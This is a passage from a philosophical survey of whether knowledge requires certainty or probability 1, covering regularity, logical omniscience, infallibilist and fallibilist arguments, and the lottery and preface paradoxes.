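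Howson's reply shows that regularity is consistent, but it does little to make y = 2x believable. If the equation is right, heads for ever from toss 11 onwards is 1,024 times as likely as heads for ever from toss 1, although the coin and the manner of tossing are the same. In a later paper, *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, Howson (2019) accepts this dependence on starting times and suggests that an infinitesimal discrepancy is tolerable. No experiment could detect the discrepancy, but the difference between an infinitesimal and 0 is just as undetectable, and regularity depends on taking that difference seriously.

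Counting sequences does not answer a version with a circle, which Parker also discusses. Suppose we mark a point on the circle, then another one radian further round, and so on without end. The marks never coincide, because no number of whole turns is a whole number of radians. Rotating the set by one radian gives the same set without its starting mark. If a dart is equally likely to hit any part of the circle, the two sets have the same probability, so the starting mark has probability 0. A defender of regularity has to say that no dart throw could be perfectly fair in this way.

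Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, object that numbering the tosses 1, 2, 3 and so on is already a choice of mathematical model. They prefer to number the tosses up to some infinite hyperreal H. Dropping toss 1 then leaves a shorter run, which is more likely to be all heads. But their run has a last toss, unlike Williamson's, so they have changed his example without answering it.

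The standard theory's zeros seem the smaller problem. The choice matters less to the question about knowledge than it might appear, since both sides agree that the coin could land heads for ever. They disagree about whether to give that outcome probability 0.

### When knowledge and certainty coincide

Halpern (1989), in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, precisely distinguishes knowledge from certainty using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An agent knows a statement if it is true in all the worlds she considers possible. She is certain of it, in a technical sense, if it has probability 1.

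Suppose an agent gives a coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, 1/2 of landing tails and 0 of landing on its edge, but considers all three possible. She is then certain that the coin will not land on its edge, but does not know it. If it does, she was certain of something false. Halpern proves that the worlds in which an agent is certain of a falsehood have a total probability of 0. This result gives only limited reassurance, because the probabilities are the agent's own and may be badly wrong.

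Knowledge and certainty coincide when a person gives positive probability to exactly the worlds she considers possible. A statement with probability 1 must then be true in all of those worlds, because any world where it was false would lower its probability below 1. Halpern shows that if every world has a positive probability, certainty obeys the laws of S5, a standard logic of knowledge in which whatever is known is true.

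van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, build this condition into their definitions, so that knowledge simply is probability 1. In one of their examples, three horses have winning chances in the ratio 3:2:1. If the agent is sure that the third horse cannot win, van Eijck and Renne remove the world where it wins from those she considers possible, and the chances of the other two become 3/5 and 2/5.

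The condition amounts to regularity, which the dart example violates. Each landing point is a separate world with probability 0, so if probabilities are ordinary real numbers, the agent will be certain of things she does not know. Halpern's definition also takes as given which worlds she considers possible. An agent who did not rule out any logically possible world would know only logical truths, so the definition can't settle whether ordinary evidence gives people knowledge.

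### Logical omniscience

On the same definition, everyone knows every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in all possible worlds. Everyone also knows all the consequences of what they know. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces it to a 1962 book by the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka.

Probability theory has the same problem, as the example of the long multiplication showed. It gives every logical truth probability 1, and if A entails B, it makes B at least as probable as A. The definition of π determines whether its millionth decimal digit is odd, so by the usual standard one answer has probability 1 and the other 0. Yet a person without a computer can reasonably give each about 1/2. The dart might hit the midpoint even though a miss has probability 1, whereas here the true answer could not be false, but the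 person should still be unsure of it.

The advice to "give the true answer probability 1" is no use to people who fall short of the theory's ideal reasoner and can't work out which answer is true. The argument from bets that guarantee a loss doesn't help them either, because anyone who has looked up the digit can make such bets with them even though they haven't been foolish. *Embedded Agency* (2019) therefore asks what makes mathematical reasoning good, if not immunity to such bets.

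The philosopher Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that a Bayesian could treat "A entails B" as a statement in its own right, with a probability between 0 and 1 until somebody finds a proof. Finding a proof can then count as learning something, which it cannot do if the statement had probability 1 all along.

Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four approaches from the logic of knowledge. The syntactic approach lists the sentences that an agent knows, without requiring the list to include their consequences. This removes the problem of logical omniscience but doesn't explain why those sentences are on the list. Another approach requires the agent to be aware of a statement before she can know it. That explains why a child doesn't know theorems she has never heard of, but not why someone wondering about the millionth digit of π doesn't know the answer, since he is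 aware of the question.

Algorithmic knowledge fits her better, because it counts an agent as knowing only what her own methods can compute. The remaining approach lets her consider impossible worlds, including some in which the digit is odd and some in which it is even, and divide her probability between them. This approach needs a rule for which impossible worlds to admit, since admitting all of them would let her doubt even that a statement follows from itself.

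Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat probabilities for mathematical statements like prices in a market. Traders buy and sell the statements, and a statement pays out once somebody proves it. The prices are good if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If a reasoner who follows such prices has no quick way to calculate a digit of π, she can give it a one in ten chance of being 7, then move to 0 or 1 once she has calculated it. The guarantees hold in the long run, though, and don't determine how confident she should be in a particular theorem today. Some incompleteness is unavoidable because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, a set of beliefs has too many consequences for anything to store.

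## If you know something, must it be impossible for you to be wrong?

People often say that if you know something, you can't be wrong about it. This may mean only that we don't use the word "know" for false beliefs, which is harmless. But it may also mean that nobody can know a conclusion whose probability is 0.999, because there is still a one in a thousand chance that it is wrong.

### What the slogan can mean

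The slogan has two readings that are easy to confuse:

- Necessarily, if someone knows that p, then p is true.
- If someone knows that p, then p is necessarily true.

Nearly all philosophers accept that, necessarily, if someone knows that p, then p is true. Logicians write this as □(Kp → p), with K for "someone knows that" and □ for "necessarily". It does not follow that if someone knows that p, then p is necessarily true (Kp → □p). Suppose Maria knows that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. She could not know this if he had won. But he could have won if the Prussians had arrived later, and then she would not have known that he lost. Similarly, everyone who is married necessarily has a spouse, but it does not follow that no married person could have stayed single.

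A belief doesn't have to be certain to meet the truth requirement, either. Suppose Paul and Rosa each have a postcard from a friend who is spending the month in France. Paul's friend is still there, but Rosa's unexpectedly flew home last night. Rosa doesn't know that her friend is in France, because that is false. Paul's belief meets the truth requirement, though his evidence is no better than hers and neither of them is certain.

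Infallibilists need a different claim. The American philosopher Adam Leite, in the encyclopedia entry *Fallibilism*, says it is that something about the knower's state of belief must guarantee that the belief is true. This means that Maria could not be in her present state if Napoleon had won, but it doesn't make his defeat necessary. Leite calls this reading "hardly a truism" and notes that fallibilists can accept weaker ones, such as that knowledge requires a close causal connection between the belief and the fact.

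### Descartes, Locke and Unger

For much of the history of philosophy, infallibilism was the usual view. Descartes held in the *Meditations* that knowledge consists in "clear and distinct perception" that excludes the possibility of error, as Climenhaga (2023) recounts in *How Infallibilists Can Have It All*. John Locke applied a similar standard to gold, which is yellow, heavy, malleable, fusible and "fixed", meaning that fire does not drive it off as vapour. We can see no necessary connection between these properties, so when we find four of them together, Locke wrote, we cannot know that the fifth will be there, "because the highest probability, amounts not to certainty".

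According to the historian of philosophy Maria Rosa Antognazza, most Western philosophers before the mid-twentieth century did not regard knowledge as a kind of belief. They compared it to seeing a fact directly, with no gap between the knower and what she knows. The comparison makes it natural to think that knowledge is infallible, because nobody can see what isn't there. But it does little to support Locke's conclusion about gold. He showed that observed samples cannot make a prediction certain, but he assumed that knowledge requires certainty, and without that assumption it doesn't follow that samples cannot give knowledge of the prediction.

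In the 1970s, the American philosopher Peter Unger tried to establish this assumption from the meanings of words. His argument, as Stoutenburg sets it out in *Unger's Argument from Absolute Terms*, begins with adjectives such as "flat". Calling a road very flat means roughly that it is very nearly flat, but calling it very bumpy does not mean that it is very nearly bumpy. Unger explained this by proposing that "flat" names a limit, the complete absence of bumps and curves, so nothing could be flatter than a flat surface. He called such words absolute terms.

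Unger argued that "certain" is an absolute term. Someone who is more certain of one thing than of another is either certain of only the first or closer to being certain of it. So a person is certain of something only if she could not be more confident of anything. Unger then pointed out that "He really knows that it is raining, but he isn't actually certain of it" sounds like a contradiction. If knowledge requires certainty, and hardly anyone is ever certain of anything in this sense, then hardly anyone knows anything. The certainty in this argument is psychological, so the argument implies that people lack knowledge because their confidence falls short, however good their evidence may be.

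Fred Dretske replied in 1981 that the standard for an absolute term can depend on what we are describing (quoted in Hauptli's 2013 *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger's "A Defense of Skepticism"*). A warehouse is empty if it has nothing in it, but light bulbs and molecules don't count as things for this purpose. In the same way, Dretske thought, knowing requires us to exclude every relevant possibility of error, but not the irrelevant ones. Stoutenburg objects that this abandons the idea of an absolute term, because if a mirror is flatter than a road, the road has some irregularity and so isn't flat.

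Even if Stoutenburg is right about what the words mean, the sceptical conclusion becomes less alarming. No table is flat by Unger's standard, but carpenters still need to distinguish the tables people call flat from the ones that wobble. In the same way, people would still need to distinguish Maria, who has read about Waterloo, from someone who is guessing.

The step from knowledge to certainty is also weak. Unger supports it mainly by pointing out that a few sentences sound contradictory, yet he describes a man who goes straight to the place where his cuff links are while doubts run through his mind. Most people would say that the man knew where they were, much as Radford said that his hesitant quiz contestant knew some history. Unger replies that people who say this are talking loosely. He adds that if "know" had a weaker sense, the contradictory sentences would also have a consistent reading.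 "He types many things, but he produces symbols only orally" stops being contradictory once we remember that "types" can mean "classifies", but no other meaning of "knows" makes Unger's sentences consistent. This is a good argument against two senses of "know", but a fallibilist can say that the word has one sense, which doesn't require certainty.

Unger (1974), in *An Argument for Skepticism*, argued differently, using two premises:

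1. If someone knows something, it is all right for that person to be absolutely certain of it.
2. It is never all right to be absolutely certain of anything.

It follows that nobody knows anything, not even that they themselves exist. Unger allowed an exception for outside considerations. If a god promised years of good harvests on condition that Max not be certain that frogs are animals, then Max should not be certain of it, even if he knows it. Apart from such cases, Unger thought that absolute certainty is always dogmatic. He had only moderate confidence in his own argument, so he avoided the absurdity of claiming to know that nobody knows anything.

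*Unger's argument for skepticism revisited* (2008) rejects Unger's support for both premises. The premise that knowledge permits absolute certainty seems easier to give up. Maria's knowledge may entitle her to believe that Napoleon lost, to say so and to write it in an exam, but not to ignore any evidence that might turn up against it.

### Climenhaga's eight claims

More recent infallibilists put less weight on how confident people are. In *A Cumulative Case Argument for Infallibilism*, Climenhaga argues that knowledge requires epistemic certainty, because infallibilism explains eight plausible claims about knowledge better than fallibilism does. He argues only against the kind of fallibilism on which we can know something whose probability is below 1, and sets aside Williamson's view that knowledge requires probability 1 but not certainty.

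One argument for requiring certainty is that knowledge differs in kind from near-knowledge. If the threshold for knowledge is any probability below 1, one can ask what one more small step in probability adds, as Jeffrey could have asked Kyburg about the 458th black ball. If knowledge requires certainty, the difference is clear, because a person who is certain has excluded every alternative.

A related claim is that knowledge has a value that near-knowledge lacks. Laurence BonJour argued that fallibilists can't explain this, since each small gain in probability seems worth as much as the last. Michael Hannon answered that knowledge marks the point at which people may stop inquiring, and that reaching this point can matter more than other gains, just as moving from 79 to 80 per cent in an exam is worth far more than moving from 80 to 81 if the pass mark is 80. Climenhaga replies that no fixed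 probability below 1 could mark this point, because how much checking is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.

He uses a bet to make the same point about action. Suppose that 0.9 is enough for knowledge, and that Maria's belief in p has that probability. She can take or refuse a bet that pays $1 if p is true and costs her $10 if it is false. The bet has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $10 = −$0.10, so she should refuse it. Yet if she knows that p, she apparently ought to be able to act as if p were true and take the bet. Raising the threshold to 0.999 doesn't help, because a possible loss of $1,000 makes the expected value negative again. Only a probability of 1 makes the bet acceptable whatever the size of the loss.

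Another of the eight claims concerns cases like those Edmund Gettier published in 1963, in which a person has a justified belief that is true only by luck. In Bertrand Russell's earlier example, a man looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Few people would say that he knows the time. Infallibilists can explain why, since the clock face didn't make it certain what time it was, whereas fallibilists have spent decades trying to add a condition that excludes every such case. Leite thinks fallibilists can simply require that the belief not be true by luck. The state of his lawn convinces him that he has moles, and although this evidence doesn't entail that he has them, it is no accident that he is right. His answer shows that fallibilists can agree that the man doesn't know the time, though it leaves open what makes a true belief lucky.

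The other four claims are that what a person knows is part of her evidence, that its falsity is not a possibility for her, that she may stop inquiring into it, and that she knows whatever she competently deduces from it. These four and the claim about action describe ways people treat what they know as settled. They are therefore less independent than a list of eight suggests, and a fallibilist who could explain how it is reasonable to treat something uncertain as settled would make progress with all of them. Leite takes this to be the central insight of fallibilism. People can treat a question as closed for present purposes and still consider new evidence. The bet is a hard case for him because Maria can't treat p as settled there.

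### What rival theories share

Climenhaga's later paper adds an argument from the many theories of knowledge that philosophers have proposed since Gettier. Some theories require a high probability, some a reliable method, and some sensitivity, meaning that the person would not have believed p if p had been false. Others require safety, meaning roughly that the belief could not easily have been false.

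At ordinary thresholds, a belief can meet either the probability condition or the sensitivity condition without meeting the other. Suppose someone correctly believes that a particular ticket in a fair 100-ticket lottery will lose. The probability is 0.99, which might be high enough. But his belief isn't sensitive, because if the person drawing the ticket had moved her hand a little to the left, the ticket might have won, and he would still have believed that it would lose. Conversely, suppose a man has a gift for foreseeing lottery results, but also has strong misleading evidence that he doesn't. His belief that his ticket will win is sensitive but not probable on his evidence.

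Climenhaga argues that the disagreements between theories of knowledge disappear if each theory's condition must be met to the fullest degree. The probability theory then requires that p have probability 1 given only what is already certain for the person, and that she believe p on that basis. Since 7,921 is 89 × 89, it has probability 1 of not being prime, but someone who guesses this in the hope of a prize doesn't know it. Someone who sees that 6 is 2 × 3, and concludes from this that 6 isn't prime, has certainty. A fully reliable method would not lead to a false belief in any possible case, and a fully safe belief would have no possible case of error either. Climenhaga concludes that each theory, suitably revised and taken to its limit, counts all and only certain beliefs as knowledge. He thinks this explains why all the theories have seemed plausible.

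The agreement doesn't show that ordinary knowledge lies at the limit. People have different standards for a clean kitchen. Some may require no visible dirt, and others few bacteria. They would all agree that a kitchen with no dirt and no bacteria at all is clean, but it doesn't follow that only such a kitchen is clean.

### Peirce and the definitions of fallibilism

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave fallibilism its name and its most influential early statement. His fallibilism was an attitude of openness to being mistaken about any subject. Leite traces similar views back to Philo of Larissa, one of the later ancient sceptics. Hardly anyone now rejects Peirce's attitude, and an infallibilist can share it. Unger's second premise, that nobody should be absolutely certain of anything, is an extreme form of this attitude.

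Philosophers disagree about whether a person can know something on evidence that does not guarantee it is true. Norton (2026), in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, quotes two well-known versions of the thesis that this is possible. In Richard Feldman's 1981 version, a person can know that p without having "logically conclusive evidence" for it. In Stewart Cohen's 1988 version, knowledge of a claim can rest on a reason that makes the claim only probable. Cohen also gives a version in which the reason makes the claim sufficiently probable.

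Feldman's definition removes the requirement that evidence entail what a person knows, without specifying a replacement. Cohen's replaces entailment with probability, and the word "sufficiently" raises the question of how much is sufficient. The two also differ about the dart. The evidence gives "the dart will miss the midpoint" probability 1 without entailing it, so if somebody can know this before the throw, Feldman's thesis is true. But the example doesn't support Cohen's thesis if "only probable" means having a probability below 1.

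Neither definition works for mathematics, where truths have probability 1 and follow logically from any evidence. The person who did the long multiplication in a hurry therefore had evidence that trivially entailed her answer, although she could easily have gone wrong. Leite reports that some philosophers call such knowledge fallible because the belief could have failed to be knowledge. He doesn't find this fully satisfying, because they want to describe a gap between the evidence and the truth, and nobody has explained what that gap is in mathematics.

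### How much knowledge would be left?

In 1988, Cohen wrote that the acceptance of fallibilism was "virtually universal". Its dominance has since weakened, and *How to be an infallibilist* (Kelp, Carter and Simion, 2022) describes the rise of a new form of infallibilism. But the main objection to infallibilism is still that it would leave people with almost no knowledge. Leite gives the example that most people know who the President is, although their evidence doesn't rule out that he died in the last five minutes.

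Climenhaga accepts the objection for the sake of argument. He assumes that people can be certain only of what they can find by introspection, such as that they are in pain, and what they can grasp immediately by thought, such as that 5 is prime. On that assumption, Maria doesn't know that Napoleon lost, or even that she has hands. Climenhaga counts this as a disadvantage of the theory but thinks its advantages are greater. He suggests that people may claim to know such things because they wrongly think them certain, or because they are speaking loosely.

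The problem seems more serious than he allows. A theory that explains why knowledge is valuable, and why it entitles people to act, loses much of its appeal if it implies that doctors, engineers and historians hardly ever have knowledge. Most of what people value as knowledge would then be something less than certain, and the infallibilist would still have to explain why it is valuable.

Some infallibilists deny that their view has this consequence. The philosopher John McDowell and others have argued that ordinary perception can be infallible. If Maria sees that there is a table in front of her, then there is one, so her seeing it guarantees that her belief is true. Leite objects that a sceptic will then ask how she knows that she is seeing a table and not dreaming of one. Even if McDowell can answer this, his account doesn't obviously extend to Locke's gold example, where the conclusion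 goes beyond anything anyone has seen.

### Does ordinary practice settle the matter?

In his 2024 book *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, Leite argues that people already have good enough reasons to conclude that scepticism is false, without any theory of knowledge. Someone who sees a bird at the window need not worry that it might be stuffed. He thinks science and ordinary life show that we can know things even if our evidence does not rule out error.

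Azzouni (2025), in *Use and mention*, denies that the way people talk and do science shows fallibilism to be true. He points out that Newton was an infallibilist, as was almost every epistemologist until after the Second World War, which would be surprising if the evidence for fallibilism were that plain. Ordinary speech supports both sides. People assume that nobody knows before the draw that a lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds, and "You never know" was for years an advertising slogan. Yet Azzouni says he is more likely to be killed by a collapsing ceiling in the next half hour than to win the lottery. If the smaller chance is enough to stop him knowing that he will lose, it seems that he can't know that he will survive the next half hour.

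However, people can also be surprisingly willing to say that someone knows something. In an example from the philosopher John Hawthorne, six children each choose a book at random and look up the capital of Austria. Five of the books are wrong, and the sixth says "Vienna". Hawthorne reports that when people are asked which child knows the capital, they tend to pick the one with the correct book, although that child got the right answer by luck.

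Neta (2026), in *What Are We Doing When We Are Doing Epistemology?*, shows that this verdict depends heavily on the details. In his version, six diplomats draw crumpled notes at random, each accusing the North Korean leader Kim Jong-Un of something, and only one note is accurate. If someone asks whether *any* of the diplomats knows that Kim did what the note says, an onlooker should answer no. Hawthorne instead asks "Which one?", which presupposes that somebody knows, and his example uses books, which people trust more than crumpled notes. So Hawthorne's example is weak evidence that knowledge can be a matter of luck.

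Neta also points out that Leite and Azzouni define fallibilism differently. Leite means that a person can know something even though her *evidence* is compatible with its being false, while Azzouni means that her *knowledge* is compatible with a possibility, or a probability above 0, that it is false. Someone could accept Leite's thesis and reject Azzouni's by holding that knowledge rules out possibilities that the evidence alone doesn't. Leite's thesis also allows that a lottery ticket holder doesn't know she has lost before the winning number is announced. She can know it afterward, although announcements are sometimes wrong. Both before and after the announcement, her evidence is compatible with her having won, so this compatibility can't be why she didn't know earlier.

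In *So, Was Moore Basically Right?*, Crispin Wright (2025) makes a more general objection to Leite. He thinks the best sceptical arguments set our ordinary beliefs about what we know against our ordinary beliefs about how knowledge has to be acquired, and repeating one set of beliefs doesn't resolve the conflict. Wright compares a row of coloured patches that runs from red to blue in steps too small to see. It is natural to think that if two patches look alike, then both look red or neither does, and by that reasoning the blue patch at the end looks red. Pointing out that it is obviously blue doesn't explain where the reasoning went wrong. Azzouni and Wright make a strong case that practice alone can't decide between the two views. People's many ordinary claims to knowledge are still evidence for fallibilism, but a fallibilist needs a theory to explain why some ordinary judgments support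 the other view.

### Kvanvig's ideal knower

The American philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, in *Skepticism and fallibilism* (2025), thinks that sceptics should also explain what knowledge would be and what people would have to be like to have it. Salow (2026), in a review of the book, also titled *Skepticism and Fallibilism*, reconstructs Kvanvig's answer as total control, meaning that a belief is knowledge only if the powers and abilities the person used in forming it completely explain why it is true.

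Kvanvig asks whether beings recognisably like us could have such knowledge. It is fairly easy to imagine improved versions of human perception or deduction that never fail, but much harder to imagine this for induction, which by its nature goes beyond the evidence. He imagines a machine that draws every reasonable conclusion from its information and withdraws conclusions when new information undermines them. Given 100 black ravens, it concludes that all ravens are black, but it withdraws that conclusion if it is then given a white one. Some bodies of information would allow the machine to take a position on every question, a condition Kvanvig calls completion. He argues that a reasoner who used induction only when it led to completion would never make a mistake, provided "truth leaves tracks", meaning that evidence for any truth exists somewhere.

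Salow objects by imagining a world that contains only 100 black ravens and one white one. An observer has seen the black ravens accurately but hasn't yet seen the white one. She concludes that all ravens are black, including the one she hasn't seen. She now has a position on every question, and she is wrong. The white raven leaves tracks, since she will eventually find it, but evidence can't correct a reasoner who doesn't yet have it.

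The obvious way to make induction infallible is to allow it only after a person has gathered all possible evidence. Salow thinks this is too far from anything that people do. It also removes the need for most induction, since an observer who has seen all 101 ravens, like the player who emptied the urn, has nothing left to infer. People need induction to draw conclusions before they have seen every raven. If no recognisable improvement of induction is infallible, that is a reason to doubt that infallibility is the ideal for inductive reasoning.

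### Norton on giving up the truth requirement

Norton (2025), a philosopher of science, would rather give up knowledge, in the philosophers' sense, than look for an infallible kind. *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* starts from the claim that people can learn about contingent matters only through inductive support from experience, which never completely rules out error. He imagines a Library of Truth for all the contingent truths of which we are certain, and its shelves are empty.

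Scientists nevertheless speak of scientific knowledge, so Norton requires a definition of knowledge to let us identify which results of our best science belong to it. If knowledge requires truth, he argues, we can't do this, because nothing we could add to strong evidence for a result would guarantee that it is true. He therefore recommends either calling a claim knowledge when experience strongly supports it, whether or not it is true, or using the word only informally. Like Jeffrey, he thinks little would be lost. Physicists expect general relativity to fail at very small scales, and they care about how well the evidence supports it in each domain.

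Norton is right that scientists don't collect evidence for a theory and then separately check that it is true. But he doesn't need to drop truth from the definition of knowledge for that reason. Evidence that strongly supports the claim that gold is denser than iron supports equally well the claim that "gold is denser than iron" is true. A scientist can therefore identify that claim as knowledge, fallibly, on the same evidence. Norton's requirement excludes this only if identifying knowledge requires certainty, and a fallibilist has no reason to accept that standard.

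Norton's proposal also has an odd result for discarded theories. In the nineteenth century, experience strongly supported the claim that Newton's laws hold at every speed. On his definition, physicists then knew this, although it is false. Most people would say that the physicists thought they knew it and had excellent reasons for thinking so. This fully accounts for the strength of their evidence and preserves the one reading of "if you know, you can't be wrong" that fallibilists and infallibilists both accept, which is that whatever is known is true.

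## Is a high enough probability sufficient for knowledge?

Fallibilists have to say how strong the evidence for a belief must be for it to count as knowledge, and they can use probability to measure that strength. On the threshold view, a true belief is knowledge if its probability is high enough and the believer meets the other ordinary conditions. For example, she must hold the belief because of her evidence, and she must not be right by luck, as the man with the stopped clock was.

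A similar view about rational belief is called the Lockean thesis. Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, defines it as the view that believing something outright is rational if and only if it is rational to have a credence in it above some threshold close to but below 1. Locke would not have extended the idea to knowledge, since he thought that even the highest probability fell short of certainty.

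The threshold view explains everyday cases easily. Kelp (2008), in *Classical Invariantism and the Puzzle of Fallibilism*, describes a dinner guest who hands the host a bottle. The host reads "Vino" on the label, sees the liquid inside and concludes, correctly, that the bottle contains wine. Most people would say that the host knows this, although an accident could have put water in the bottle. On the threshold view, he knows it because the label and the look of the bottle make his conclusion extremely probable. The view also gives knowledge a place in the Bayesian account of evidence, whereas Jeffrey was content to leave it out.

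It is hard to say how high a probability would have to be to suffice for knowledge. *Impurism, practical reasoning, and the threshold problem* rejects the suggestion that a person's practical situation fixes this threshold. A vague threshold might be acceptable, since the word "tall" has no sharp boundary either. But lotteries are a problem for the view that a high enough probability suffices, wherever the threshold lies.

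### A million tickets and one winner

Kyburg, who thought people should accept whatever is probable enough, was also the first to set out the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. If the threshold for rational belief is 0.999, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Yet the probability that all of them will lose is 0, because one has to win.

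Douven traces the paradox to a conflict between the Lockean thesis and two other principles. According to the conjunction principle, if it is rational to believe each of two statements, it is rational to believe that both are true. So if it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose, repeated use of this principle makes it rational to believe that they will all lose. According to the no-contradictions principle, it is never rational to believe an explicit contradiction. But anyone who believes that every ticket will lose and that one will win believes a contradiction.

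The conjunction principle conflicts with the threshold at 1,001 tickets. The probability that the first k tickets will all lose is 1 − k/1,000,000. For 1,000 tickets this is 0.999, which just reaches the threshold, and for 1,001 tickets it is 0.998999, which does not. So a person may believe that the first 1,000 tickets will all lose, and may believe that ticket 1,001 will lose, but may not believe that all 1,001 will lose. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because for any threshold below 1 a large enough lottery would cause it.

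Kyburg gave up the conjunction principle and accepted that a rational person's beliefs can be jointly inconsistent. Olsson (2006), in *Levi and the Lottery*, objects that anything follows logically from inconsistent beliefs, and that someone who deliberately adopts them is certain to have at least one false belief. Both points are true, but the second is less damaging than it sounds. In a million-ticket lottery with one winner, a person who believes of every ticket that it will lose has 999,999 true beliefs and one false one. A person who avoids the error by having no opinion about any ticket also gives up all the true beliefs.

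The American philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that people should settle such questions one at a time. In Olsson's illustration, an inquirer accepts whatever has a probability of at least 0.99. Once she accepts that ticket 1 will lose, she takes the winner to be among the other 999,999 tickets, so each of those now has a slightly higher probability of winning. She continues to exclude tickets until 99 remain. The next ticket's probability of losing is then 98/99, or about 0.9899, which is below her threshold, so she stops without having contradicted herself.

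Her beliefs are consistent, but she has almost certainly excluded the winning ticket, because by the original odds the chance that it is among the last 99 is 99 in a million. If she had started from the other end of the row, she would have ended up with different beliefs and equally good reasons for them.

### From belief to knowledge

The same paradox might seem to show that nobody can know that a ticket will lose. Dana Nelkin sets out an argument of this kind in the opening chapter of Douven's collection. If Jim knows that his ticket will lose, he also knows that every other ticket will lose, because his evidence about each of them is just as good. But he knows that one ticket will win, so he knows things that cannot all be true, which is impossible.

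A defender of the threshold view can resist the step from Jim's ticket to the others, because equally good evidence does not always bring equal knowledge. Paul and Rosa had equally good evidence, from postcards, that their friends were in France, but Rosa did not know that her friend was there, because her friend had flown home. Similarly, Jim does not know that the winning ticket will lose, because it will win.

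Hawthorne (2004), in *Knowledge and Lotteries*, has an argument that avoids this reply. Suppose ticket 1,000,000 is going to win a million-ticket lottery, and Jim believes of each of the other tickets that it will lose. All 999,999 of these beliefs are true and each has a probability of 0.999999, so on the threshold view Jim knows every one of them. He also knows that some ticket will win, so he can deduce that ticket 1,000,000 will win. If deduction from known premises always gives knowledge, he knows this too. But his only evidence is the odds, which give that ticket one chance in a million.

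The argument depends on closure, the principle that people know what they competently deduce from things they know. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly distinguishes single-premise closure, which covers deductions from one known statement, from multi-premise closure, which covers deductions from several. Jim combines a great many premises, so someone who holds the threshold view can accept single-premise closure and reject the multi-premise form.

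### The preface paradox

The preface paradox, which David Makinson introduced in 1965, gives a reason to doubt multi-premise closure that does not involve a lottery. Suppose a historian writes a book containing 500 claims. She has checked each one carefully, and each has a probability of 0.99, independently of the rest. The probability that they are all true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. She believes every claim in the book, yet she should expect about five errors and could reasonably write in the preface that some surely remain.

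Unlike in the lottery, nothing guarantees that the book contains a mistake, and her evidence for each claim may be a letter or a witness rather than a bare statistic. Suppose that, by luck, all 500 claims are true. If a probability of 0.99 is enough for knowledge, she knows each of them. By multi-premise closure, she could then come to know that the book has no errors just by joining the claims together, although that conclusion is very improbable on her evidence. Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne’s Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, discuss a version in which the claims are everything that a person knows. They say that she would be arrogant to infer that all of it is true, and that if she did and was right, this would be "a happy accident" and not knowledge.

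Hawthorne replies that small risks cannot add up in such a case, because if a person knows something, there is no chance that it is false. Hill and Schechter think this confuses two senses of "chance". In one sense, there is a chance that a claim is false if its falsity is consistent with everything the person knows. A known claim then has no chance of being false, but this follows from the definition and doesn't show how strong the person's evidence is. In the other sense, the chance is a probability. Each of the historian's claims still has a 1 per cent probability of being false, and these are the risks that add up. Their answer is convincing if people can know things whose evidential probability is below 1, but on Williamson's probability-1 view they cannot.

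Hawthorne also points out that it sounds odd to accept each premise of an argument, agree that the premises entail the conclusion, and then refuse to accept the conclusion. Hill and Schechter explain the oddity by what people expect in conversation. Someone who lists premises and says what follows from them normally wants the listener to draw the conclusion.

They add that multi-premise closure seems obvious because people think of short arguments. If two premises each have a probability of 0.98, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.96, which is nearly as high. Few people ever work through a 500-premise argument in their heads, so they seldom meet a case in which the principle fails.

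### The newspaper and the odds

Rejecting multi-premise closure protects the threshold view from the paradoxes, but not from a simpler problem that doesn't involve combining beliefs. Most people would say that a woman with a ticket in a million-ticket lottery doesn't know that it has lost until she reads the winning number in the newspaper. *Winners and Losers in the Folk Epistemology of Lotteries* (2014) reports five experiments in which people tended to draw the same contrast. Yet newspapers surely print wrong numbers more often than once in a million.

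The woman with the newspaper still knows the odds, so the report adds to her evidence and makes it more probable that she has lost. A defender of the threshold view could say that this small increase takes her past the threshold. To test the view, we need a case in which the report leaves more doubt than the odds alone.

Suppose that another woman, Ines, has one of the ten tickets in a village raffle. The local paper, which misprints the winning number once in a thousand times, prints a number that isn't hers. Before she reads it, her chance of having won is one in ten. Afterwards it is about one in 9,000, so the probability that she has lost is about 0.9999. For the lottery player who has only the odds to go on, that probability is 0.999999, so Ines's chance of being wrong is more than a hundred times as large. But if Ines has lost, it seems that she knows this and the lottery player doesn't.

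No threshold gives that result. If the threshold is at or below 0.9999, both women know that they have lost. If it is between 0.9999 and 0.999999, only the lottery player knows. If it is higher still, neither does. Kelp credits this difficulty to Stewart Cohen and illustrates it with a wine bottle. A lottery can always have enough tickets that losing is more probable than the bottle containing wine.

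Nelkin draws a similar contrast for rational belief. She thinks it was rational for her to believe news reports that a vote on Theresa May's Brexit plan had been postponed, although newspapers make mistakes and she sometimes misreads them. But she thinks it would not be rational to believe, on the odds alone, that a ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose. On her account, the difference is that the evidence about the ticket is purely statistical. If she is right, the kind of evidence matters as well as its strength, which is also the starting point for theories that appeal to safety or normic support.

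### Knowing that you can't afford a safari

A further problem arises when a highly probable claim follows from something that people ordinarily claim to know. Speaks (2006), in *The Lottery Paradox*, quotes Hawthorne's example of a person of modest means who says that he won't have enough money to go on an African safari this year. His friends will usually accept that he knows this. But winning a major lottery prize would give him enough money, so his statement entails that he won't win one. He seems to know that he won't have enough money for the safari, but not that he won't win the lottery.

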